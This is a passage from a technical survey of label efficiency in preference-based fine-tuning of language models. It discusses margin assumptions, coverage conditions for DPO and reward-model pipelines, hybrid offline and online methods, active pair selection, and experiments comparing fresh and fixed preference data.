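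For text, nobody can search all the responses that π₀ might produce. In practice, one can generate several responses and keep the one with the highest estimated reward, but the result also depends on whether a good response is among them. Picking the top-ranked response also removes the KL penalty's protection against errors in the reward model. The theorem does not need this protection because it assumes that the true reward is in the class and that π₀ covers every response under consideration.

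Kang's simulations use the six-response set-up of Wu and colleagues. In the online runs, at η = 1, 2 and 3, regret per round is close to zero well before round 100, and total regret levels off. For the offline runs, Kang fits two curves to the average regret over 200 datasets, with the number of comparisons, n, between 100 and 1,000. An exponential explains 88% of the variation in log regret, and a 1/n curve explains 66%. In the exponential fit, regret halves about every 144 comparisons. Average regret is already about 0.0001 at n = 100, so the fit mostly describes how the last few mistakes disappear.

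### How strong the margin assumption is

A bound with a logarithmic dependence on ε can still depend strongly on the margin. If one of two responses has a true advantage of Δ, the other wins at least half of n comparisons with probability at most cosh(Δ/2)^(−n). The table uses this formula to show how many useful comparisons are needed to bring the expected loss below ε.

| Advantage Δ | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 |
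|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 58 | 77 |
| 0.1 | 1,840 | 3,690 | 5,530 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 184,000 | 368,000 |

Each tenfold reduction in ε adds a fixed number of comparisons, about 18/Δ² when the advantage Δ is small. At Δ = 0.01, either choice meets a target of ε = 0.01 without any comparisons, but a target of 0.001 takes 184,000.

These counts require a margin only for the true reward, but the theorem makes the much stronger assumption that every reward function the learner might fit has one. Step 1 of the proof shows that a small change in the reward cannot change the best response. So if the parameters can move continuously from any reward function in the class to any other, all candidates must agree on the best response to almost every prompt, which leaves nothing to learn. Linear rewards whose weights can take any value in a ball form such a class, as do neural networks with freely adjustable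 weights. The theorem is therefore informative only if the candidates fall into separate groups.

The class in Kang's simulation does not satisfy the condition either, because it includes a reward function that gives all responses the same score. Kang acknowledges this and checks the margin only for the true reward. Kang had to generate 47 random problems to find one in which the best of the six responses led by at least 0.2 for all 20,000 prompts. The fast decline in regret suggests that a margin for the true reward can be enough in practice, but the theorem does not prove this.

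For text, even the true reward is unlikely to have a uniform margin. Changing a comma or swapping in a synonym usually produces an answer of nearly the same quality, so many responses are nearly as good as the best one. Kang defends the uniform-margin assumption by arguing that people cannot reliably tell such answers apart, and that the assumption restricts attention to differences that matter to them. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) adds that annotators often disagree in real preference data and suggests treating imperceptible differences as ties. But frequent disagreement also suggests that close calls are common.

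Grouping equivalent answers helps only if quality drops clearly between the best group and the next. A long series of answers, each slightly worse than the one before, has no such drop. A learner could instead accept any answer within some tolerance of the best, but its loss can then be as large as the tolerance. Reducing the tolerance in proportion to ε brings the number of comparisons back to about 1/ε².

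For M possible preference models and finitely many responses, Kang proves that the chance of a wrong choice after t online comparisons is at most (M − 1)e^(−κt), where κ is now a positive constant that shrinks as e^(−2η). The result needs no explicit margin assumption because finitely many models always have a smallest detectable difference, though it can be tiny. Here the best response is the one most likely to beat the equilibrium policy, so the result also covers cyclic preferences.

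### Users with different preferences

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* extends these rates to users with different preferences. The reward for user i is λ_i·φ(x,a), and the learner has to estimate both the shared features φ and each user's weight vector λ_i. The user-diversity condition requires any error in the shared features that is large enough to change someone's best response to be detectable in the comparisons. It holds if the users' weight vectors span every feature dimension, which takes at least as many users as dimensions. With this condition and the uniform margin, Kang again obtains bounded online regret and an offline sample complexity of order log(1/ε).

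Kang also calls the condition necessary, because without it regret must grow at least as fast as log T for any learner that samples every response about as often as π₀ does. However, the proof of the offline theorem derives a positive γ from compactness and the margin alone, and another theorem in the paper shows that a positive γ is equivalent to user diversity. Under the paper's assumptions, the condition therefore always holds and the lower bound never applies.

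## Adding new responses or new labels to a fixed dataset

A developer can add to an existing preference dataset in two ways. The model can generate new responses during training, without new labels, or annotators can label new pairs. Much of the literature calls both "online", although training without new labels is only on-policy.

### Global and local coverage

Unlabelled responses can reduce how much a dataset has to cover, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Importance of Online Data*. They compare DPO with the classic pipeline of reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Both methods use the same labelled pairs from π₀, but the theorems assume different coverage:

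- Global coverage, for DPO: no policy makes any response more than C_glo times as likely as π₀ does.
- Local coverage, for the pipeline: no policy within a KL divergence κ of π₀ makes any response more than C_loc times as likely.

Suppose the learned reward has mean squared error e² on responses from π₀. Then the gap in regularized value is at most of order C_glo·e for DPO. For the pipeline, it is at most of order C_loc·e with κ = 2ηB if all learned rewards lie between −B and B. Since e² shrinks as 1/n, both sample complexities grow as 1/ε² and differ only in the coverage factor.

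Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. In the following example, which is close to the one in the proof, η = 2 and the dataset compares only A with B.

| Response | Reward | π₀ | π* | Another policy with the same DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 88% | 44% |
| B | 0 | 50% | 12% | 6% |
| C | 0 | one in a billion | about 0 | 50% |

On these pairs, the DPO loss depends only on how much more likely A is than B. This is the same for the last two policies, so no number of such comparisons can distinguish them. The last policy has a KL divergence of 9.8 from π₀ and a gap of 5.2, even though no reward exceeds 1. In the proof, π₀ never produces C, so the divergence is infinite.

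Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) say in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that it is unclear whether DPO would ever return the policy in the proof. That policy minimizes the loss, so whether DPO returns it depends on the optimizer and the network. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out the reverse problem, that the DPO loss has no explicit gradient towards good responses missing from the comparisons. Shared features can help with this. In a simulation by Song and colleagues with 100 responses and 16 features, the data covered only half of the responses and the best one was in the other half, but both DPO and the pipeline raised its probability.

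A reward model with outputs between −1 and 1 rules out the last policy in the table. At η = 2, the optimal policy for such a model makes no response more than e⁴ (about 55) times as likely as π₀ does, so C stays rarer than one in ten million. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the pipeline could fail in the same way if its learned rewards were unbounded, but clipping keeps them within a fixed range.

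The limit on rewards therefore provides most of the protection. Local coverage can be nearly as demanding as global coverage. In the example, κ is 4, and a policy within that distance of π₀ can still produce C 22% of the time, so C_loc is about 220 million, compared with one billion for C_glo. Replacing C_loc with the ratio limit of 55 in the proof gives a far better bound. Zhao and colleagues' later second-order argument also improves the rate, to about ηD²/ε labels from π₀ for a bounded reward.

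Only DPO and similar methods need global coverage. An offline learner that uses pessimism needs coverage of only the target policy, a condition that Ji and colleagues describe as both necessary and sufficient for offline KL-regularized bandits.

Global coverage is also not always enough for DPO. Song and colleagues' theorem assumes that the policy's implied reward is accurate on responses from π₀, which may be impossible if the policy class is too small. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy is uniform, so C_glo is only 3.

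If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO at η = 1 sets θ close to 1 to match their reward difference. The probability of the best response then falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.85, no matter how many labels the learner has. If the learner instead has equal numbers of all three comparisons, as a uniform π₀ would produce on average, DPO makes the best response more likely.

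### HyPO: unlabelled responses for the KL penalty

Song and colleagues' own algorithm, HyPO, adds an explicit KL penalty to DPO. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of labelled pairs from the old dataset and compute the DPO loss.
2. Generate new responses from the current policy.
3. Use log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) on these responses to estimate the gradient of KL(π‖π₀).
4. Update the policy to reduce the DPO loss plus λ times the KL divergence.

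The new responses have no labels or reward-model scores. They help because the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, which the dataset may not contain. In the example, half of the last policy's responses are C, each with a log-ratio of about 20, so a few unlabelled samples are enough to detect a problem that would not show up in any number of comparisons between A and B.

The theorem for HyPO replaces the penalty with a hard limit, KL(π‖π₀) ≤ 2ηB, and gives a gap of order C_loc·e, as for the pipeline. In the example, this limit excludes the last policy but allows another with the same DPO loss that produces C a fifth of the time. Song and colleagues train the penalized version, which avoids this. Among policies with the same DPO loss, minimizing the sum of loss and penalty selects the one closest to π₀, so C stays about as rare as it was. But if λ stays fixed relative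 to the average DPO loss, the penalty keeps the policy closer to π₀ than π* is, even with unlimited labels.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO on Reddit summaries with two Pythia models and on general chat with Llama 3 8B Instruct. DPO and HyPO used the same preference labels.

| Model | Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| | KL divergence from π₀ | 44.9 | 27.1 |
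| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| | KL divergence from π₀ | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| | MT-Bench score | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The theory predicts the lower divergence. The chat results are harder to attribute to the KL penalty because HyPO also penalized long answers in those experiments. HyPO's MT-Bench score only matches the initial model's 8.10, and an epoch took 18 hours instead of 3. On summaries, HyPO still has a lower win rate than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that the classic pipeline commonly uses. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better than the one implied by DPO.

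### Relabelling with a reward model

A reward model fitted to the old labels can't add information about what people prefer. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that the pipeline and DPO return the same policy, whatever the coverage, if the reward models and policies represent the same reward functions, optimization is exact, and the policy class contains the solution. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' separation, which relies on limiting the learned rewards, something DPO doesn't do.

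Swamy and colleagues found that DPO performed better when a reward model labelled newly generated responses. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same summary comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model. They then generated 25 summaries per post, scored them with the reward model, and ran DPO on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring summaries. Training on these new pairs beat training on the original pairs for the same number of gradient steps. It also improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the original pairs.

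Both runs used the same regularizer, so weak regularization in offline DPO cannot be the whole explanation. To test whether redundant samples simply make optimization easier, Swamy and colleagues also generated summaries for additional posts. This nearly tripled the training set but barely changed the win rate.

They propose instead that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a learner needs fewer labels to find a good reward model than to find a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size, which supports this explanation. If the explanation is right, the reward model lowers the sample complexity without any new labels, but their theorems do not quantify the reduction.

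### New labels on top of an old dataset

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, combine an old dataset with new labels. Their algorithm, HPO, extends XPO, the method with an exploration bonus by Xie and colleagues. Round t works as follows:

1. Sample one response from the current policy and one from a comparison policy, and have an annotator label the pair.
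2. Draw γ labelled pairs at random from the old dataset.
3. Sample t + γ unlabelled responses from the comparison policy for the bonus.
4. Minimize the bonus plus the DPO loss on all new pairs and the γ old ones.

With γ = 0, this is XPO. After T rounds, the best policy of the run has a gap in regularized value of at most order

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √( (1 + γ/T) · S · log(|Π|T/δ) · log T / T ).

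S measures how often a policy can be badly wrong about new pairs after fitting the earlier ones. The old pairs count as earlier ones, so they can only reduce S. The factor 1 + γ/T limits how heavily the learner can rely on the old pairs.

For rewards that are linear in d features and γ of order T, Bose and colleagues derive a gap of order R_max·e^(2R_max)·√(d·d_hyb/T), up to logarithms, where d_hyb is the number of directions in feature space that the old data cover poorly. For a fixed reward range, reaching a gap of ε then takes on the order of d·d_hyb/ε² new labels, again up to logarithms.

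They compare this with lower bounds of order d²/ε² for learners that use only offline or only online labels. The proofs use the fact that two rewards with Gumbel noise can simulate one Bradley–Terry label. A learner that needed too few labels could therefore solve a linear bandit with fewer rewards than known results allow. Neither lower bound covers a learner that combines old and new labels, and both proofs use plain reward, although the abstract calls the bounds matching.

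The table shows the counts for d = 100 and ε = 0.1, with all constants equal to 1.

| Coverage by the old data | Poorly covered directions | New labels: d·d_hyb/ε² | Old labels needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Partial | 20 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Good | 2 | 20,000 | 980,000 |

The last column follows from the online lower bound. An online learner could have collected the old pairs itself, so in the worst case the old and new labels together must total at least d²/ε². A dataset of N old labels can therefore reduce the number of new labels needed by at most N. The bound for HPO doesn't include the size of the old dataset. In that bound, a direction counts as covered once its variance in the old data exceeds about 1/T, which can happen with far too few labels to estimate the reward accurately.

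The proof does not establish the reduction from d² to d·d_hyb, because it bounds S by a sum over directions and then drops the terms for directions the old data cover well. With γ = T, a direction with variance λ in the old data contributes about log(1 + 4/λ). Differences between feature vectors have length at most 2, so the variances average at most 4/d and these terms average at least log(1 + d). With 100 features, this lower bound is about 4.6, while a direction with no old data contributes about 15 when T is a million and V_max is 1. With these terms included, old data with good coverage reduce the bound by only a logarithmic factor. The count d·d_hyb/ε² is still plausible if the old data already determine the reward accurately in the covered directions.

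Bose and colleagues' simulation uses 500 possible responses, 100 features and 500 old pairs from π₀. With the same total number of labels, HPO reaches a smaller gap than the offline and online methods. An online learner could also have drawn its first 500 pairs from π₀, so HPO's advantage may reflect poor early sampling by the online methods more than any special value of old labels.

### Other bounds for combining old and new data

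Two-stage sampling, the method by Zhao and colleagues, already needs only a near-linear number of new labels for some old datasets. If the old data consist of about η²D² labelled pairs from π₀, they can serve as the method's first batch, and about η/ε new labels are enough. In the earlier example with D² = 250 and η = 10, 25,000 old pairs reduce the number of new labels needed for ε = 0.001 from 35,000 to 10,000. Unlike HPO's exploration, this guarantee requires good coverage by π₀.

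For general reinforcement learning, *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) proves lower bounds for learning from both old and new data. With N₀ old samples, N₁ new ones and a coverage coefficient C, regret is at least of order N₁/√(N₀/C + N₁), up to logarithms. An old sample counts for about 1/C of a new one in this bound. If we ignore logarithms and set the constants to 1, reducing average regret to 0.01 per new sample takes at least 10,000 new samples without old data. With 9,000 old samples, the minimum falls to 1,000 if C = 1 and 7,000 if C = 3.

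The same paper finds that old data must cover the optimal policy to improve the final policy much, but can reduce regret by covering any suboptimal policy. Bose and colleagues emphasize that HPO can benefit from old data containing none of the optimal policy's responses. These findings can both hold because labels on poor responses give information about good responses that share their features. Before training, a developer could also use optimal design to choose pairs that cover the directions the old data doesn't.

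Two other methods start from old data. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024) turns old preferences into an initial belief about the rewards. The learner then draws reward functions at random from its current belief and acts on them. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from expert demonstrations instead of comparisons. Its regret bound approaches zero as the number of demonstrations grows, but when that number is fixed, the bound still grows as √T, which corresponds to 1/ε² new labels.

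## Label counts in experiments that choose which responses to compare

In active preference querying, an online learner generates many responses to each prompt and requests a label only for the most informative pair. This changes which of the generated responses get a label, unlike the exploration bonus in XPO, which changes what the policy generates.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested the idea in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* with a fixed language model. They used the labels to train only a reward model, and the learner answered each prompt by generating 100 responses and returning the one with the highest estimated reward. Random pairs needed 30,000 labels to reach a win rate that the best selection rule reached with about a tenth as many. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), by a team with several of the same members,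 is the largest experiment of this kind and trained the language model too.

### Four algorithms on the same prompts

The starting model is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after supervised fine-tuning. The team used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. Human annotators are replaced by a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It draws each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, and labels arrive in batches of 64. Performance is the simulator's average probability of preferring the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

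All four algorithms fit a reward model to the labels and train the policy against it:

- Offline RLHF collects all its labels on pairs from the starting model, then fits the reward model, then trains the policy.
- Periodic RLHF does the same every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. Each time, the new pairs come from the latest policy, and both models start again from their initial parameters and train on all labels so far.
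- Online RLHF updates both models after every batch. It samples 16 responses to each prompt and labels two of them at random.
- Information-directed exploration is online RLHF with a rule for choosing which two of the 16 responses to label.

Up to its first 25,600 labels, periodic RLHF is the same as offline RLHF.

### Selecting the pair with the most disagreement

The selection rule needs a measure of how uncertain the estimated rewards are. Asghari and colleagues use an epistemic neural network, whose output depends on an extra input drawn at random. This input selects one of 100 small reward networks that share the same large transformer. The more the output varies with the input, the more uncertain the estimated reward. Each small network combines a part with fixed random weights and a part that learns. Training brings the networks' predictions together on responses like those in the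 data, but on other responses the random parts keep the predictions different. These additions increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. For each pair, the algorithm computes the variance, across the 100 networks, of the predicted probability that the first response wins. It sends the pair with the highest variance to the simulator. If every network predicts 50%, the variance is zero because their predictions are identical, even though the label would be a coin toss. If half of them predict 90% and half 10%, the variance is 0.16, and whichever label comes back is nine times as likely under one half's prediction as under the other's.

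One prompt in the paper asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

The algorithm uses an ensemble of 100 reward functions in place of the infeasible search that KL-UCB needs to compute its bonus. It uses the disagreement among these functions only to choose which comparisons to label and, unlike KL-UCB, does not raise any estimated reward.

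### Preventing collapse during online training

For a response Y paired with Y′, the policy parameters move in the direction

(p − 1/2 + c) · ∇log π(Y|x) − λ · ∇KL(π_avg‖π).

Here p is the reward model's probability that Y beats Y′, and π_avg is a policy whose parameters are a moving average of recent parameters. Asghari and colleagues call the small positive constant c an affirmative nudge. The algorithm uses every pair in both orders, so without c the two responses would get equal and opposite weights.

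Without the nudge, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave a lower final win rate. Adding the nudge c prevented the collapse without lowering the final win rate.

The paper does not explain why such a small term works. If the responses came exactly from π, the average of ∇log π would be zero, and a constant would have no effect on average. But the algorithm samples only from the five most likely tokens at each step and picks most of its training pairs by estimated reward. The term therefore probably keeps probability on the kind of text the algorithm samples and away from text the reward model has never scored.

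### The measured saving and the projected one

With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. This tenfold saving is a measurement. The paper's other headline figure, that one million online labels would match one billion offline labels, is an extrapolation. To obtain it, Asghari and colleagues fitted

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

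to each algorithm's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants that differ between the algorithms.

Setting two such curves equal makes the number of offline labels proportional to a power of the number of online labels. Between the two headline figures, online labels rise from 20,000 to one million, a factor of 50, and offline labels rise from 200,000 to one billion, a factor of 5,000. The exponent is therefore log 5,000 / log 50, or about 2.2. If the first match took 15,000 online labels instead of 20,000, the exponent would be 2.0. The table shows the effect of changing the exponent.

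| Online labels | Offline labels if the saving stays tenfold | With exponent 2 | With exponent 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 5 million | 6.6 million |
| 1 million | 10 million | 500 million | 1 billion |

The last entry is 5,000 times the size of the offline dataset in the experiment. The fitted formula also assumes that both algorithms approach a win rate of 100%. If the online curve levels off below that, the projected saving is too large. If the offline curve levels off first, no number of offline labels would be enough.

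### Why an exponent near 2 does not confirm the theory

The exponent of 2.2 is only the ratio of the two fitted values of b, so it can't show by itself that offline learning needs 1/ε² labels and online learning 1/ε. Those rates would give a similar exponent, 2, because the offline count would grow as the square of the online count. But values of 0.22 and 0.1 give the same ratio as 1.1 and 0.5, and the smaller pair would mean that both algorithms learn far more slowly than either theoretical rate.

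Win rate is also a different quantity from the suboptimality gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% win rate corresponds to a reward advantage of 2.2, and a 99% win rate to an advantage of 4.6. If the win rate follows the fitted formula, the reward therefore keeps rising by roughly equal steps with each tenfold increase in labels. In the theorems, by contrast, rewards are bounded and the gap to a fixed best policy shrinks to zero.

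The penalty here is on distance from a moving average of the model, which follows the model as it changes, so nothing ties the result to a fixed policy π₀. The fast rates come from the curvature that a fixed penalty around π₀ gives the objective. With that penalty, the sample complexity of offline learning can also be near-linear in 1/ε, so the theory does not predict that learning online changes the exponent of 1/ε.

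Coverage could explain why the online advantage grows with the target win rate, even if the online and offline label counts have the same dependence on ε for any one target policy. A policy with a higher win rate gives answers that the starting model produces more rarely, so offline data become less useful as the target rises. The online learner's data improve along with its policy, so its label count can grow more slowly than the offline count.

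### Limits of the comparison

The same simulator provides the labels and judges the result, so fitting the simulator's quirks counts as progress. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a weak reward model served as both annotator and judge, win rates often exceeded 90% while accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than ten points. The Gemini-based simulator is much stronger, but Asghari and colleagues report no score from an independent judge.

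The simulator also exactly follows the Bradley–Terry model that the learner assumes. Real annotators disagree with one another and can have cyclic preferences, and it is unknown how much of the saving would remain with them.

All the offline data come from the starting model, whereas public preference datasets often include responses from stronger models, which cover good answers better. The experiment therefore doesn't show that online learning beats every fixed dataset by a factor of ten.

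The offline and online algorithms also differ in other ways. For each label, the online algorithms update the policy on eight ordered pairs of responses, while the offline algorithm updates it on two. The online algorithms train on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, while the offline algorithm trains on random pairs. Only the online algorithms have the nudge. Asghari and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately, which makes the comparison fairer but does not show how much each difference contributed. Periodic and online RLHF also did much better than offline RLHF over the full run, so choosing informative pairs accounts for only part of the saving.

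### Labelling only where the reward models disagree

A learner can also save labels by skipping some prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) have the learner request a label only if its uncertainty about the pair exceeds a threshold. For rewards that are linear in d features, they prove that the number of labels is at most of order d²/Δ², up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of rounds. Δ is the smallest reward gap, across all prompts, between the best response and a worse one. This is close to the margin assumption in Kang's work, and it is just as doubtful for text. Their practical version replaces the missing labels with the model's own predictions, and it matched DPO with about half the labels.

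Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, apply the same principle to online training with an ensemble of 20 reward models. After eight rounds in which every prompt gets a label, each round works as follows:

1. Sample 20 responses to each of 128 prompts from the current policy, and record which response each reward model ranks highest.
2. Compute how evenly these top choices are spread, and split the batch into prompts with high and low disagreement.
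3. For a high-disagreement prompt, take the favourite of one randomly chosen reward model, pair it with the response whose reward relative to it is most uncertain, and request a label.
4. For a low-disagreement prompt, take the pair that the ensemble is most confident about and use its prediction as a synthetic label.
5. Update the policy with DPO on all pairs, but update the reward models only on the real labels.

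The method also discards pairs that the typical reward model considers close to a tie.

One baseline is online DPO on random pairs. Another, COPO, adds an exploration bonus based on how often similar responses have appeared. The baseline closest to AERO is SEA, from *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). SEA selects pairs with an ensemble in nearly the same way as AERO but doesn't decide for each prompt whether a label is needed. Liu and colleagues distinguish between learning from paid annotators, where only the final policy matters, and learning from live users, who have to read every response. Sample complexity is the relevant measure for paid annotators and regret for live users, and both SEA and AERO select pairs to reduce sample complexity.

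The table gives the labels used by the end of training and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model | Online DPO | COPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 64,000; 8.8% | 64,000; 11.1% | 45,300; 11.5% | 27,300; 11.7% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 64,000; 12.9% | 64,000; 12.5% | 45,300; 14.2% | 31,500; 15.3% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 38,400; 40.5% | 38,400; 38.9% | 27,300; 44.4% | 18,300; 44.4% |

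AERO used 51% to 57% fewer labels than online DPO and 30% to 40% fewer than SEA, with win rates at least as high. On the 8-billion-parameter model, AERO matched online DPO's final win rate after 6,600 labels, about a sixth as many as online DPO used. SEA matched it after 9,300, so most of that reduction comes from features the two methods share. These results come from single runs, and scores on Arena-Hard weaken the case for any of the methods. With a correction for style, AERO's 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.2%, online DPO's 17.7% and the initial model 17.0%, with uncertainties of about 1.5 points.

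In a control experiment, Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts for labelling but chose them at random. The mean win rate was lower at every label budget, which supports their routing method. However, the synthetic labels agreed with the real annotator, a fixed reward model that always gives the same answer for a given pair, on only 76% of 6,381 pairs.

Saving labels also takes more computation. Over three runs with the smallest model, AERO used about 110,000 fewer labels than online DPO but about 93 more GPU-hours, or roughly 1,200 labels saved per extra GPU-hour. This is a good trade if people provide the labels.

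### When uncertainty is the wrong criterion

In their 2024 experiments, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that choosing the most uncertain pair, as Asghari and colleagues do, worked very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling draws two reward functions at random from the ensemble and compares the response that each scores highest. The most uncertain pair may consist of two poor responses, and learning which is worse does not help to find the best one. This may matter less when the policy itself improves, because fewer of its responses are then poor.

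Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a related reason. Suppose the goal is to predict the winner of every pair in a collection. An estimated reward difference of 3 ± 2 already identifies the winner, while an estimate of 0.1 ± 0.5 does not. A rule based only on interval width would still choose to label the first pair. Their method divides the uncertainty by the size of the reward difference, which shifts labels towards pairs with small differences. They also prove a bound on the number of labels that depends on how small the differences are.

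But pairs of responses close in quality can be poor training data for the policy. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used 30 language models to generate responses to about 60,000 prompts, then compared rules for choosing one pair per prompt. A large language model scored the responses from 1 to 5, and the higher-scoring one in each pair was labeled as preferred. The reward ensemble learns as labels arrive, but the model being trained never generates the responses, so this is selection from a pool, not online learning. The table gives the average scores of the selected responses and the gains over the initial 8-billion-parameter model, in percentage points.

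| Selection rule | Preferred response | Rejected response | Four benchmarks, after DPO | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.5 | 3.6 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair | 3.7 | 3.2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.9 | 4.6 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Likely best with likely worst | 4.8 | 2.0 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible difference | 4.7 | 2.1 | +12.0 | +33.9 |

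The most uncertain pairs came disproportionately from small, older models, whose quality is erratic. DPO then trained the model to prefer mediocre answers to slightly worse ones. Double Thompson sampling selected excellent answers but paired them with others almost as good. The last two rules aim to select pairs with a large difference in quality, and with 5,000 to 10,000 labels they outperformed random selection with 60,000. The paper bases its claim of needing one-sixth of the data on this result.

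The advantage for reward models is less certain. Over five runs, the last two rules gained an average of 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the 27.8 points in the single run with random pairs. Part of the advantage for the policy may come from a weakness of DPO. In repeated runs that appear to use the original UltraFeedback pairs, DPO gained 3.5 points and IPO 10.6, so changing the loss helped almost as much as choosing better pairs.

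Oh and colleagues found no such advantage in online DPO. Their rule selects the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. Across models of up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, it did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. They tested only this one rule, which has no ensemble and so cannot measure how uncertain its predictions are. The source of the responses may matter as much as the selection rule. Responses from thirty models of very different sizes differ widely in quality, but several samples from one policy are often about equally good, which leaves little room for a selection rule to help.

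Selecting pairs did make training more stable in one case. When Oh and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless, some runs on random pairs collapsed, and average benchmark accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points with two of the judges. Accuracy barely changed with selected pairs.

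## Experiments that compare fresh and fixed preference data

In the Gemma experiments, the online learner collected new labels, chose which pairs to label and trained on more pairs per label than the offline learner. Other experiments change fewer things at once, so they give better evidence on whether fresh data, meaning responses from the current model, are more useful than fixed data. Several of them collect no new preference labels and instead use a preference model fitted to the old labels to evaluate the fresh responses, which makes the training on-policy but not online.

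### Five explanations tested in 2024

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, gave offline and on-policy learners the same preference labels. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human annotators, labelled four public datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and chat. The offline learner trained its policy directly on these pairs. The on-policy learner first fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, then used it to judge new responses from the current policy. Both minimized the IPO loss on policies with 770 million parameters. The on-policy learner needed more generated responses and more computation.

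Tang and colleagues compare policies at the same KL divergence from the initial model, which they treat as a budget. For both methods, the win rate first rose as the policy moved away from the initial model, then fell as it over-optimized. The on-policy learner generally had the higher win rate at a given divergence, and its peak was higher on all four tasks, even though the offline learner had a tuning advantage because its results pooled runs with many different settings. A policy with more reward at the same KL divergence also has a higher regularized value at every η, so the comparison is close to the one in the theorems.

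The table lists the explanations they tested for the gap.

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data cover more responses | Save every pair from the on-policy run, shuffle the pairs and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on chat |
| The fixed responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the final on-policy model | Win rate only slightly above the initial model's |
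| Offline policies rank responses less accurately | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Little correlation |
| The fault lies in the contrastive loss | Fine-tune only on the better response of each pair | The gap remains, except on chat |
| The policy is too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap shrinks slowly |

The first test isolates the effect of data order, because training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the on-policy run exactly. A little shuffling did no harm. But the test doesn't rule out coverage in the theorems' sense, which concerns the pairs that receive true labels, because those pairs were the same for both learners. Shuffling also changes the policy that minimizes the IPO loss, since IPO's target depends on which other responses are in the data. With the simpler loss from the fourth test, training on shuffled data did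 about as well as on-policy training. With larger policies, shuffled training came closer to on-policy training on two of three tasks. Data order therefore seems to matter most for small models and contrastive losses, which suggests a problem with optimization.

The second result seems odd because the offline learner hardly improved even though it trained on responses from a much better model. Poor coverage is a likely reason. Comparing two excellent responses doesn't show how either compares with the ordinary answers that the initial model mostly gives. The loss can fall while both excellent responses stay rare, much as DPO's loss in the earlier example did not depend on the probability of the unlabelled response C. Tang and colleagues found that offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the initial model.

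The third test showed that models that rank answers more accurately do not necessarily write better ones. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. The on-policy models ranked slightly less than half correctly but wrote better answers.

### How fresh the responses need to be

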